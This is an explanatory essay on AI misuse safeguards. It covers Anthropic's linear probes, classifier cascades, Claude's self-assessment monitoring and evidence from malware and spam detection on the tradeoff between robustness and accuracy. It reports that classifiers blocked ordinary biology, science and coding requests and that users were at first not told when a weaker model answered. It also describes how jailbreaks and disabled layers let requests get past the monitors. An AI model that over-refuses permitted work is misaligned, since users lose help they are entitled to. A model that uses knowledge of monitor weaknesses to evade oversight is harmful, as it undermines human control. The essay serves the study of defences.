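A linear probe needs little compute. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that reads every layer of Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, which is difficult. Scores from single tokens are unreliable, but averaging over the whole text is worse. In the earlier study of low-compute classifiers, a probe that averaged activations over an entire prompt did worse than the smallest dedicated classifier, because a short dangerous passage barely changes the average of a long text.

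Cunningham and colleagues therefore average over a short window during training. With activations *a*, weights *w* and constant *b* as before, the smoothed score at token *t* is

z̄ₜ = (1/M) × Σ (w · aₜ₋ₖ + b), summed over k = 0, 1, …, M − 1

where M is the length of the window. Sixteen tokens worked best, and both shorter and longer windows let more attacks through. In live use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. It then has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last sixteen scores.

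The training labels cause another problem, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe something dangerous. Ordinary training would label the shared paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and would push the probe towards a score of 50 percent throughout it. The researchers avoid this by weighting tokens unequally:

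loss = Σ qₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), summed over t = M, …, T

qₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ / τ), summed over s = M, …, T

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the exchange, and *y* is 1 if the exchange is harmful and 0 if not. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty for wrong predictions. If the probe gives an exchange probability *p* of being harmful, the penalty is −log(p) when the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − p) when it is harmless. The weights *q* add up to 1, and tokens with higher scores get more weight. The constant τ controls how unequal the weights are, and the researchers set it to 1. If τ were near 0, almost all the weight would go to the highest-scoring token, and if it were very large, all tokens would get nearly equal weight.

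Suppose the smoothed scores at three points in an answer are −4, −4 and 3. The last point gets 99.8 percent of the weight. If the answer is harmful, the loss is about 0.06, whereas equal weights would give 2.7 and train the probe to raise its scores for the harmless opening. If the answer is harmless, the loss is about 3.0, compared with 1.0 under equal weights. This weighting penalizes a confident false alarm heavily, which makes sense because one flag can permanently stop an answer.

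The researchers tested the probe, which read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break Anthropic's classifiers. They excluded anyone whose attempts had gone into the training data. The probe missed about 1.4 percent of the attacks when it used all of the model's layers and more when it used fewer. That was better than the small classifier from the first stage of the earlier cascade and almost as good as the one based on Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers. The attacks were also old and aimed at other systems, and according to the earlier study, probes might do worse under direct attack because they are part of the model being attacked.

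### Adding the scores together

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the probe and the separate classifiers made the same mistakes, by comparing how each system ranked the exchanges from most to least suspicious. The probe's ranking differed more from the Haiku-based classifier's than the two separate classifiers' rankings differed from each other, even though all of them had trained on the same kind of data.

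A plausible explanation is that the probe uses different evidence. A separate, smaller classifier has to interpret the text itself, while the probe uses the stronger guarded model's internal representation of it. If a disguise confuses the classifier but not the guarded model, the probe may still respond to the hidden meaning. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

The researchers then combined pairs of systems by taking a weighted average of their scores. Adding the probe to the Haiku-based classifier cut successful attacks substantially, while adding the smaller separate classifier helped only a little. They chose the weights using the same exchanges on which they measured the results, which makes every combination look slightly better than it is. This probably matters little for the best pair, since equal weights worked almost as well.

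The final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses a similar combination:

1. The probe scores each exchange as the model writes its answer.
2. If the score stays below a low threshold, the answer continues without further checks.
3. If the score passes the threshold, a second classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. This happened to about 5.5 percent of traffic.
4. The system computes a final score and refuses the request if that score is too high:

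z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The percentage comes from a December 2025 trial in which Anthropic ran the system on real traffic. The system would have refused 0.05 percent of requests, or about one in every 110 that reached the second classifier. The low first threshold makes the probe harder to evade, because even a mildly suspicious exchange goes to the second classifier.

Adding scores also reduces the damage when the second classifier makes a mistake. Suppose the system refuses any exchange with a final score above 0, an attacker has fooled the second classifier into a score of −2, and the probe still gives 3. The final score is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 2 = 0.75, so the system refuses the exchange. In a simple cascade, the second classifier would have let it through. If the probe mistakenly gives a low enough score, though, the system never runs the second classifier, so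 nothing can correct the mistake.

Paid attackers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 queries, compared with five in 569,000 for the first cascade. If the two systems were equally easy to break, attackers would still have found one or none in the final system about half the time. These counts therefore don't show that the final system is stronger, but they give no sign that it is weaker, even though it uses much less compute. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

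### What the savings are measured against

The savings that Cunningham and colleagues report have different baselines.

| Saving | System | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 times | First cascade, with two separate classifiers | One exchange classifier reading all traffic |
| About 8 times | Final system, with probe and classifier | First cascade |
| About 40 times | Final system | One exchange classifier reading all traffic |
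| About 29 times | Final system | The older pair of input and output classifiers |
| 100 times | Probe and Haiku-based classifier, on stored test exchanges | The Haiku-based classifier reading every exchange |

The fourth row follows from the paper's figures for relative compute: 100 for the older pair, 150 for the exchange classifier, 27.8 for the first cascade and 3.5 for the final system. The exchange classifier uses the most compute of the four, so savings measured against it are larger than savings measured against the older pair.

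The cascade design accounts for only part of the first reduction in compute, which was 5.4-fold. Replacing the exchange classifier with a newer, better-optimised one cut compute to a third, even when it screened all traffic. The remaining factor of 1.8 came from screening traffic with a smaller model first. The probe then cut the first stage's compute to almost nothing, and sending 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage instead of 10 percent cut the remaining compute by a little under half.

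The original 2025 classifiers added about 23 percent to the compute needed to run the model. If the older pair in the comparison added about the same, the final system adds 3.5 percent of that, or roughly 0.8 percent. A developer could now run many more safeguards with the compute the old defence used, though the extra ones would help only if they caught different attacks.

### The model's refusals and its review of its own conversations

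Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring alongside its classifiers. Safety training makes the model itself a layer, but a weak one against prompts designed to get past it. In the 2025 test, Claude alone stopped only 14 percent of such prompts. It may refuse a much larger share of undisguised harmful requests.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a form of offline monitoring that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The user sees neither the instruction nor the assessment.

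The method needs little extra computation because the system still has its internal computations for the conversation in memory, so it does not reprocess the text. It adds less than 2 percent to the computation, according to the Chinese technology account AI寒武纪 (2026) in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*. Like the probe, it reuses the guarded model's computations, but it uses the whole model to make the judgement.

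On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, not with a verified list of harmful conversations, so they leave out any misuse that both systems miss. Such shared misses could be common because, according to AI寒武纪, Anthropic trained the self-assessments on examples from a stronger Claude model.

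In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O’Shei (2026) points out that a separate moderation model, unlike a model reviewing its own answers, is at least isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. If a jailbreak convinces Claude that a request is legitimate, Claude may still believe so when it reviews the exchange moments later, and its refusals and self-assessments would then fail together.

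There is also evidence that the layers make different errors. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. In one case described by AI寒武纪, self-assessment identified more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. These cases do not show how much misuse all the layers miss together.

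Self-assessment also improves as models get larger. Across four model sizes, it caught about 16 percent of violations with the smallest model and 96 percent with the largest, at the same false positive rate. When Anthropic left all examples of cyberattacks or fraud out of the training data, self-assessment still caught those kinds of misuse almost as often. It can therefore catch attacks on unfamiliar subjects, which a classifier trained for particular subjects may miss.

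Self-assessment does much worse against attackers who can tell when it has flagged them. When it was tested as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79 to 54 percent, so about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked still did. In ordinary monitoring, it missed far fewer, 22 percent of flagged conversations, although the two tests differed too much for a strict comparison. Anthropic therefore uses it only for monitoring and does not tell users when it flags them. The company's live safeguards remain in place, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Monitoring that happens after the answer has gone out cannot prevent the first harmful answer, but it can lead investigators to an account before a long project is finished.

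A false positive rate of 1 percent would be far too high for blocking, and high even for human review, since a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false flags. Anthropic reduces the load by grouping each day's flags by organisation and sending accounts with several serious ones to its safety staff. This works if false flags are independent. Suppose a customer has 20 harmless conversations in a day, each with a 1 percent chance of a false flag. The chance of three or more flags is about one in a thousand. But a vaccine researcher whose work regularly resembles misuse might have a 20 percent chance each time, and would get three or more flags on 79 percent of such days. Some innocent users may therefore be sent for review repeatedly.

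### Layers that are not running

Calculations about layered defences assume that every request passes through every layer. Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many vendors lacked screening that could stop someone seeking chemical or biological weapons.

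The classifiers' miss rate on that traffic was 100 percent, however well they had done in tests. The number of exchanges does not show how many were harmful, and most contractors were presumably doing ordinary work. But someone with bad intentions would have needed only a jailbreak that got past Claude's own refusals, not one that also fooled the classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues encountered a smaller version of the problem while developing their system, when bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks. They recommend testing the system end to end, because a configuration error can disable a good classifier. If several layers share software, one such error can disable them all at once, even when their classifiers have different weaknesses.

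## The price of robustness in lost accuracy and false alarms

Hardening a classifier against evasion usually reduces its accuracy somewhat on ordinary traffic. Research on images, spam and malware has explained and measured this loss. Anthropic's classifiers have had the same problem since 2025, although some of the loss turned out to be avoidable.

### Ordinary error and robust error

A classifier's ordinary error is the share of items that it gets wrong as they arrive. Its robust error is the share that it gets wrong when an attacker can first change each item within stated limits:

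ordinary error = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

robust error = P[ f(T(x)) ≠ y for at least one permitted change T ]

Here *f* is the classifier, *x* an item and *y* its true label. Robust accuracy is 1 minus robust error. Leaving an item unchanged counts as a permitted change, so robust error is never lower than ordinary error.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some tasks no classifier can be highly accurate both with and without an attacker. In its example, one strong cue points to the right label 95 percent of the time, and many weak cues are each barely better than a coin toss. A classifier that averages enough weak cues is right more than 99 percent of the time. An attacker can shift every cue slightly, which makes the weak cues point the wrong way but doesn't reverse the strong one. The averaging classifier's accuracy then falls below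 1 percent, while a classifier that uses only the strong cue scores 95 percent with or without an attacker.

Mixing the two kinds of cue does not solve the problem. If the strong cue is right with probability *p*, and the classifier's ordinary error is at most δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

When *p* is 0.95, a classifier with 99 percent ordinary accuracy can have at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and one with 96 percent can have at most 76 percent.

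The 19 percent figure follows from the 5 percent of items on which the strong cue is misleading. A classifier that is wrong on only 1 percent of all items must follow the weak cues on at least four-fifths of these. On the other 95 percent, the strong cue is correct, but the attacker alters the weak cues to point the other way. The classifier cannot distinguish these altered items from the first group, so it again follows the weak cues at least four-fifths of the time, and now they are wrong. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the 95 percent right, which is 19 percent of all items.

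In this example, the attacker alters items of both kinds. Spammers alter only spam, but a similar tradeoff arises when a message's strong cue suggests spam and its weak cues look harmless. Blocking such messages also blocks the 5 percent of legitimate mail that fits this description, while delivering them lets the disguised spam through.

More training data would not help in the example, because the conflict lies in the cues themselves. But Tsipras and colleagues built the example so that no cue was both reliable and hard to fake, and a real task may have such a cue. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) similarly attributes the loss to shortcuts, cues that predict the label only under training conditions, and recommends features that cause the label. The scripts that malicious PDF files need to work are close to such features.

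### Spam filters and harmless words

A small spam filter shows the same conflict. Suppose it gives "pills" a weight of +3, "offer" +2, "meeting" −2 and "minutes" −2, and blocks any message that scores above 4. A spam message with "pills" and "offer" scores 5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "minutes", the score drops to 1 and the message gets through.

The developer can prevent this by removing the negative weights, but the filter may then flag more legitimate mail. For example, it might flag a pharmacist's email to a colleague about the minutes of a meeting that discussed an offer on pills, because words like "meeting" and "minutes" would no longer lower the email's spam score.

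| Message | Words it contains | Original filter | Filter without negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spam | pills, offer | 5, blocked | 5, blocked |
| Spam with harmless words added | all four | 1, delivered | 5, blocked |
| The pharmacist's message | all four | 1, delivered | 5, blocked |

The padded spam and the pharmacist's message contain the same four words, so no choice of weights or threshold can separate them. The filter would need other evidence, such as the order of the words or the sender's history.

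Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed in 2005 that spammers could get past filters by adding a few "good words" that are common in legitimate mail. The defence in the example makes the filter monotone, which means that adding something to an item can never lower its score:

score(item + additions) ≥ score(item)

Malware researchers have applied the same idea to programs, since malware authors would rather add harmless code than remove code their malware may need. In 2018, Inigo Incer and colleagues built a monotone malware detector and reported that its detection rate dropped by about 13 percent, which they regarded as the tradeoff for security.

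*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two ways to build a detector with guaranteed robustness. A developer can use any classifier with only features that attackers find hard to change, or a monotone classifier with only features that attackers can increase but not decrease. The paper also proves that every robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotone one with suitable feature processing. A developer who wants a guarantee therefore has to find features that meet one of these restrictions and still separate harmful items from harmless ones.

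### What a guarantee costs malware detectors

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured how robustness affects accuracy and false alarms in Android malware detectors. They used 224,965 apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malware. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one, and the strongest attacker knew everything about the detector.

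The researchers scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches (recall) with the share of its flags that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares four kinds of detector with their monotone versions. The F1 scores are for ordinary apps, with no attack under way.

| Kind of detector | F1, original version | Detected malware that then evaded it under the strongest attack | F1, monotone version | Share of F1 lost |
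|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 100% | 23.6 | 23% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 100% | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network with a fixed list of features | 37.5 | 100% | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets, the researchers' own design | 48.1 | 96.5% | 38.4 | 20% |

None of the attacks evaded any of the monotone versions. The monotonicity guarantee lowered the detector's F1 by between a fifth and two-thirds, depending on how the researchers built it.

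The usual neural network adds up the contributions of all an app's features, so harmless features can cancel malicious ones. MalSets instead scores each feature separately on 200 internal scales and keeps only the highest value on each scale:

score = Σ wⱼ × max[ φⱼ(s) over all features s ] + b, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

Here φⱼ(s) is the value of feature *s* on scale *j*, and *w* and *b* are learned numbers. Adding a feature can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, so the score never falls. The restriction applies only to the last step here but to every weight in the older neural network, which probably explains much of the difference in performance loss.

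MalSets can also use features that were absent from its training data. Most earlier detectors use only a fixed list of features from their training period, but 85 percent of the distinct features in the test period did not occur in the training year. Letting the monotone detector use all of them raised its F1 from 35.0 to 38.4.

The extra features also reduced the number of cases like the pharmacist's. If a harmless app contains every feature that a monotone detector can detect in a malicious app, the detector must score the harmless app at least as high. Herzog and colleagues found such a harmless app for 32 percent of the malware when the detector used 10,000 features, 14 percent when it used 100,000, and 3 percent when it used all of them.

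Better technique recovered much of the lost accuracy. With no attack, the monotone MalSets scored higher than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison, most of which the strongest attacker could evade almost every time. But the same design without the monotonicity restriction scored 48.1, so at that level of technique the guarantee still lowered the score by about ten points.

The guarantee covers only added content. It does not cover an attacker who rewrites or hides the malicious part, and the researchers did not test such attacks. Someone who wants a harmful answer from a language model can likewise reword the whole request. A monotone score would stop only padding, where the attacker surrounds a harmful passage with harmless text.

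One part of Anthropic's 2025 design worked on a similar principle, although this comparison is an inference. Anthropic trained the output classifier partly on the highest score an answer had reached so far. Harmless text at the end of an answer could not undo an earlier flag, because the system had already stopped the answer. Text before the harmful passage could still influence the score, so the protection was partial.

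### Training on disguised attacks

Adversarial training is a less strict way to harden a classifier. For each training example, the developer searches for the permitted change that fools the classifier most, and then trains on the changed version:

choose weights to minimise: average over examples of [ max over T of loss( f(T(x)), y ) ]

In the example with one strong cue and many weak ones, ordinary training gives a simple linear classifier more than 99 percent ordinary accuracy but less than 1 percent robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives it 95 percent on both. However, adversarial training does not prove that the classifier is robust, and it may not protect against changes the search did not cover.

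Adversarial training can also improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tsipras and colleagues found that it helped when they had few training images, particularly of handwritten digits, because the altered copies of those images worked as extra data. As the number of training images grew, the benefit shrank, and the adversarially trained models eventually did worse on ordinary images than normally trained ones.

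Herzog and colleagues ran a practical version of the same idea. The strongest attacker disguised every malicious app, and the disguised apps replaced the originals in the pool from which the detectors received their monthly training examples. The results varied widely:

- The linear detector learned nothing useful, and the attacker still disguised all the malware that it had caught.
- For a detector called DRMD, the share of caught malware that the attacker could disguise fell from 100 to 26 percent.
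- For the unrestricted version of MalSets, the share fell from 96.5 to 24.5 percent.

Unrestricted MalSets scored an F1 of 36.7 in this test, slightly below the monotone version's 38.4. When the attacker also made each app look so harmless that it was unlikely to be chosen for labelling, the unrestricted score fell to 30.3 and the monotone score did not change. The monotone version is therefore better for a defender who expects most malware to be disguised, but if disguises are rare, the unrestricted detector's higher score on ordinary apps matters more.

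### Few true flags among thousands

A classifier's false alarms are also a bigger problem when harmful items are rare. Stefan Axelsson made this point in 2000 about intrusion detectors, which search computer networks for break-ins. The frequency of what a detector looks for is called the base rate, and people who ignore a low base rate overestimate how often a flag is correct.

Suppose a language model service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the harmless ones. It flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 in every 100 flags are correct. In general,

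share of flags that are correct = b × d / [ b × d + (1 − b) × f ]

where *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. Perfect detection would barely help, raising the share from 1.9 to 2.0 percent. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in 105,000.

Spam filtering is much easier in this respect. When spam made up 85 percent of email, about 99.99 percent of the messages flagged by a filter with the same two error rates would have been spam. A misuse classifier can have the same error rates as a spam filter and still produce flags that are nearly all false.

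Whether this matters depends on what the developer does with a flag. Blocking an exchange may be reasonable even if the flag is probably wrong, since blocking 5,000 exchanges in 10 million is a small sacrifice for stopping 95 dangerous ones. But closing an account because of a single flag would punish an innocent user about 98 times out of 100.

An average false alarm rate also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Suppose that 1 percent of the 10 million exchanges concern chemistry or biology and that all the false alarms fall among them. An overall rate of 0.05 percent then becomes 5 percent for those exchanges. This example exaggerates the concentration, but Anthropic's researchers found in 2025 that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

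### Training from written rules

Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples that Claude generates from the constitution, including translated and disguised variations. According to Anthropic's 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers, the researchers used a version of Claude that had not been trained to refuse, but they still had to filter out accidental refusals. They also used a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and contractors supplied extra harmless prompts.

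The constitution's list of harmless topics was as important as its list of harmful ones. For the chemical weapons classifier, the harmless list included crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, so that the classifier would learn to recognise chemical weapons and not wrongdoing in general. Without enough harmless examples close to the forbidden subject, a classifier can easily learn to flag the whole subject.

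The first prototype worked well against attackers but refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product. The researchers expanded the harmless list, reset the thresholds and trained on more variations. Under the same rules, the improved system refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

A higher threshold alone would have let more attacks through. But when the researchers tested the improved system on a sample of attack prompts from their earlier tests, fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype, which had cut the success rate from 14 percent to 0.5 percent. Better training must therefore have contributed. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the attackers had designed those prompts to beat the prototype.

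The researchers also trained classifiers with these improvements on the rules about chemical weapons. They chose thresholds that caught as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false alarms on three sets of test prompts below fixed limits. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, this system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic noted that the increase was not statistically significant.

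The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by an estimated 23.7 percent, based on the number of tokens they read. An average prompt, including its context, had about 19,300 tokens and an average answer about 600. The two classifiers were the same size, so the input classifier accounted for about 97 percent of the added compute. Later designs, described above, have removed most of this overhead.

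### Refusal rates in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues compared the refusal rates of four later systems on real traffic. The last column shows how many refusals each rate would produce in 10 million requests.

| System | Requests refused | Refusals per 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Cascade of two separate classifiers | 0.036% | 3,600 |
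| Final system, with linear probe | 0.050% | 5,000 |

These rates count all refusals, including correct ones, but if harmful requests are as rare as in the earlier example, nearly all the refusals are false alarms.

Moving to an exchange classifier nearly halved refusals, and attackers found fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt. The classifier could improve on both measures because it had more information, reading the prompt and answer together. This fits the malware results, where a detector that could read more features gave up less accuracy for its robustness guarantee.

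The final system's refusal rate was about 39 percent higher than that of the cascade before it. The linear probe's extra flags on harmless science questions may explain some of the increase. The final system also guarded a newer model, and its rate came from a single month of traffic, so users may have asked different questions. Anthropic accepted the higher rate in a system that needed much less compute.

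The same paper compares the final rate of 0.05 percent with 0.38 percent for the 2025 system as if both were refusal rates, but the 0.38 figure was the increase in refusals over a model without classifiers. It also came from a small sample and a system for chemical weapons only. Compared with the 0.073 percent in the table, which is a better baseline, refusals fell by about a third, much less than the drop from 0.38 to 0.05 suggests.

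### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The company judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, so it launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

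Simple decision theory shows why a developer might block requests that are probably harmless. If a classifier's score is an accurate probability of harm, blocking is worthwhile whenever the score exceeds

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. The great majority of blocked requests would then be harmless. Real scores are less reliable than this calculation assumes, which is another reason to leave room for error.

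The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a harmful request normally scores 0.9 and a jailbreak lowers its score to 0.6. A classifier with a threshold of 0.7 lets the request through, but one with a threshold of 0.5 still blocks it. Anthropic also says that weak jailbreaks may unlock only requests inside the margin that were unlikely to be harmful anyway.

In cybersecurity, the margin covers much routine work. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to allow many low-risk dual-use requests but says it still blocks a large fraction of them. Anthropic also acknowledges that some harmless requests, such as help with debugging, will be caught by mistake.

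Fallback makes each false alarm less harmful because the user still gets an answer. In the formula above, if fallback makes a false alarm a tenth as harmful, the best threshold is also about a tenth as high. A developer with a fallback therefore has a reason to flag more requests, provided the weaker model cannot give dangerous help. This is an inference from the formula, and Anthropic has not given it as an explanation.

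*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it answered itself on Agents' Last Exam, an independent test of longer tasks. On the tasks its safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6 percent. The overall rate was 22.0 percent, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15 percent of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much fallback lowers the pass rate.

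The loss was much greater on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, where Fable 5's score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent. If the score fell because testers marked blocked questions wrong, the classifiers blocked about 40 percent of the questions the model would have answered correctly. These are questions for science students and researchers, the group most likely to be near the margin.

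Typical users noticed less. The trade site Tech Jacks Solutions reported that Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but pointed out that this average means little to people whose questions tend to trigger the classifier. The figure is not comparable with the earlier system's 0.05 percent refusal rate, because a session can include many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects. Developers also complained of flags on ordinary questions about servers and system configuration.

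The angriest complaints were about secrecy. Anthropic had planned not to tell users when it weakened Fable 5's answers to some requests about building advanced language models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", according to Understanding AI, and within days Anthropic changed it so that users would see when a weaker model took over. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), while warning that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers. Telling users about the switch doesn't reduce false alarms, but users who know about it can rephrase a question or take it elsewhere.

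Later in June, Anthropic added a classifier to block a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had found. It stopped the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. This quick improvement in robustness reduced accuracy, as expected from the older research.

### Better training data or more risk

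In August 2026, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier and reported about 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks in its own tests. The company had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The classifier now usually allows questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less than students and patients.

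This result could have come from the new classifier better separating harmless from dangerous requests, from Anthropic accepting a narrower margin and a higher chance of missing dangerous requests, or from both. Anthropic says the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and its diagram of the update shows a smaller margin. It also says it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use material, but it gives no miss rate for either version.

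The earlier evidence suggests that better training can account for a large share of such a gain. In the 2025 experiments, which held the false alarm limits fixed, larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of disguise each generally raised the share of attacks caught. Training on disguised examples did not force a trade-off in those experiments, perhaps because the classifiers were still short of data, as in the image experiments where adversarial training helped most with small training sets. The launch version of the biology classifier also had a lot of room for improvement, since it blocked almost the whole subject.

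But blocking almost all of biology, which makes a classifier inconvenient, also makes it hard to evade, because an attacker has to hide the subject of the request completely. Once the classifier allows questions about health and education, the attacker can try to disguise a dangerous request as one of those. The August classifier could be better by every ordinary measure and still be easier for a skilled attacker to evade than the one it replaced.

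A direct test would run the same disguised harmful requests through both versions. Suppose the launch version missed 10 out of 1,000. If the August version also missed 10, better training would explain the whole improvement. If it missed 40, part of the improvement would have come from letting more harmful requests through. A fixed set of requests would still favour the newer classifier if that classifier's training data included similar attacks, so the test would also need people trying to break the August version in particular.

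## Testing classifiers against attackers who adapt

Most published results for misuse classifiers come from static tests, in which the tester collects attacks first and then counts how many get past the classifier. In an adaptive test, people who know about the defence attack it directly and change their method until something works or their time or money runs out. The two tests measure different quantities:

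static result = average of success(a, f) over every attack *a* on a fixed list

adaptive result = highest success(a, f) among the attacks *a* that someone can find within a budget *B*

Here *f* is the guarded system, and success(a, f) is the share of harmful requests that it answers when the attacker uses *a*. Suppose a list has ten attacks. Nine never work, and one works on 90 percent of requests. The static result is 9 percent, but an attacker who finds the tenth attack gets 90 percent. If the tester's list leaves out that attack, the static result is zero. A longer list helps only a little, because some attacks that work against *f* will not exist until somebody looks for weaknesses in it.

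Static tests also become less informative with use. Developers train classifiers on known attacks, so a high score on those attacks eventually shows little more than that the training worked. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who test only on synthetic examples can overfit, improving their score on a limited set of cases without improving the defence. They also recommend having people attack the classifier regularly. A static test is still a quick way to compare two versions of a classifier, and a poor score is cause for concern.

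### How security researchers learned this

In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organisations used the learned intrusion detectors that did well in research papers. Part of their answer was that real network traffic varies far more than laboratory data.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) measured how common flawed evaluations were by checking 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten pitfalls. Every paper had at least three. In 90 percent of the papers, the data did not fully represent the real problem, and more than half did not deal properly with attacks on the classifier itself. The researchers then wrote to the papers' authors, and all 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the pitfalls.

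An Android malware detector can score well for the wrong reason. Datasets often take most of their harmless apps from Google Play and most of their malware from Chinese stores. Arp and colleagues trained a well-known detector called Drebin on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from two Chinese stores, and it caught 96.4 percent of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, it caught only 84.6 percent. Drebin had partly learned to recognise where an app came from, and one of the five features that most strongly indicated a harmless app was the web address of the Google Play store.

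The problem barely showed in overall accuracy, which fell only from 99.4 to 98 percent. Harmless apps outnumbered malware ten to one, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been 91 percent accurate.

Arp and colleagues advise researchers to assume, in most cases, that attackers will target the system and adapt to it, and to test it where possible against attackers who have full knowledge of it. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading their list of common pitfalls before designing an experiment.

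Many published defences against images altered to fool classifiers have later failed. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten published methods for detecting such images. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen newer defences, even though their developers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. Developers may stop attacking their own defence once it seems to hold, while outsiders have a reason to continue. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same weakness in recent defences for language models, most of which failed against adaptive attacks.

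### Shortcuts in prompt classifiers

Prompt classifiers can make the same mistake as the Android detector. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total. Of these, 47 percent were malicious, including jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, then trained linear probes on the activations of several open-weight models.

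Researchers usually mix all the datasets, train a classifier on one part and test it on the rest. Fomin also trained on every dataset except one and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The score was the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 on the usual test and 0.912 on the stricter one.

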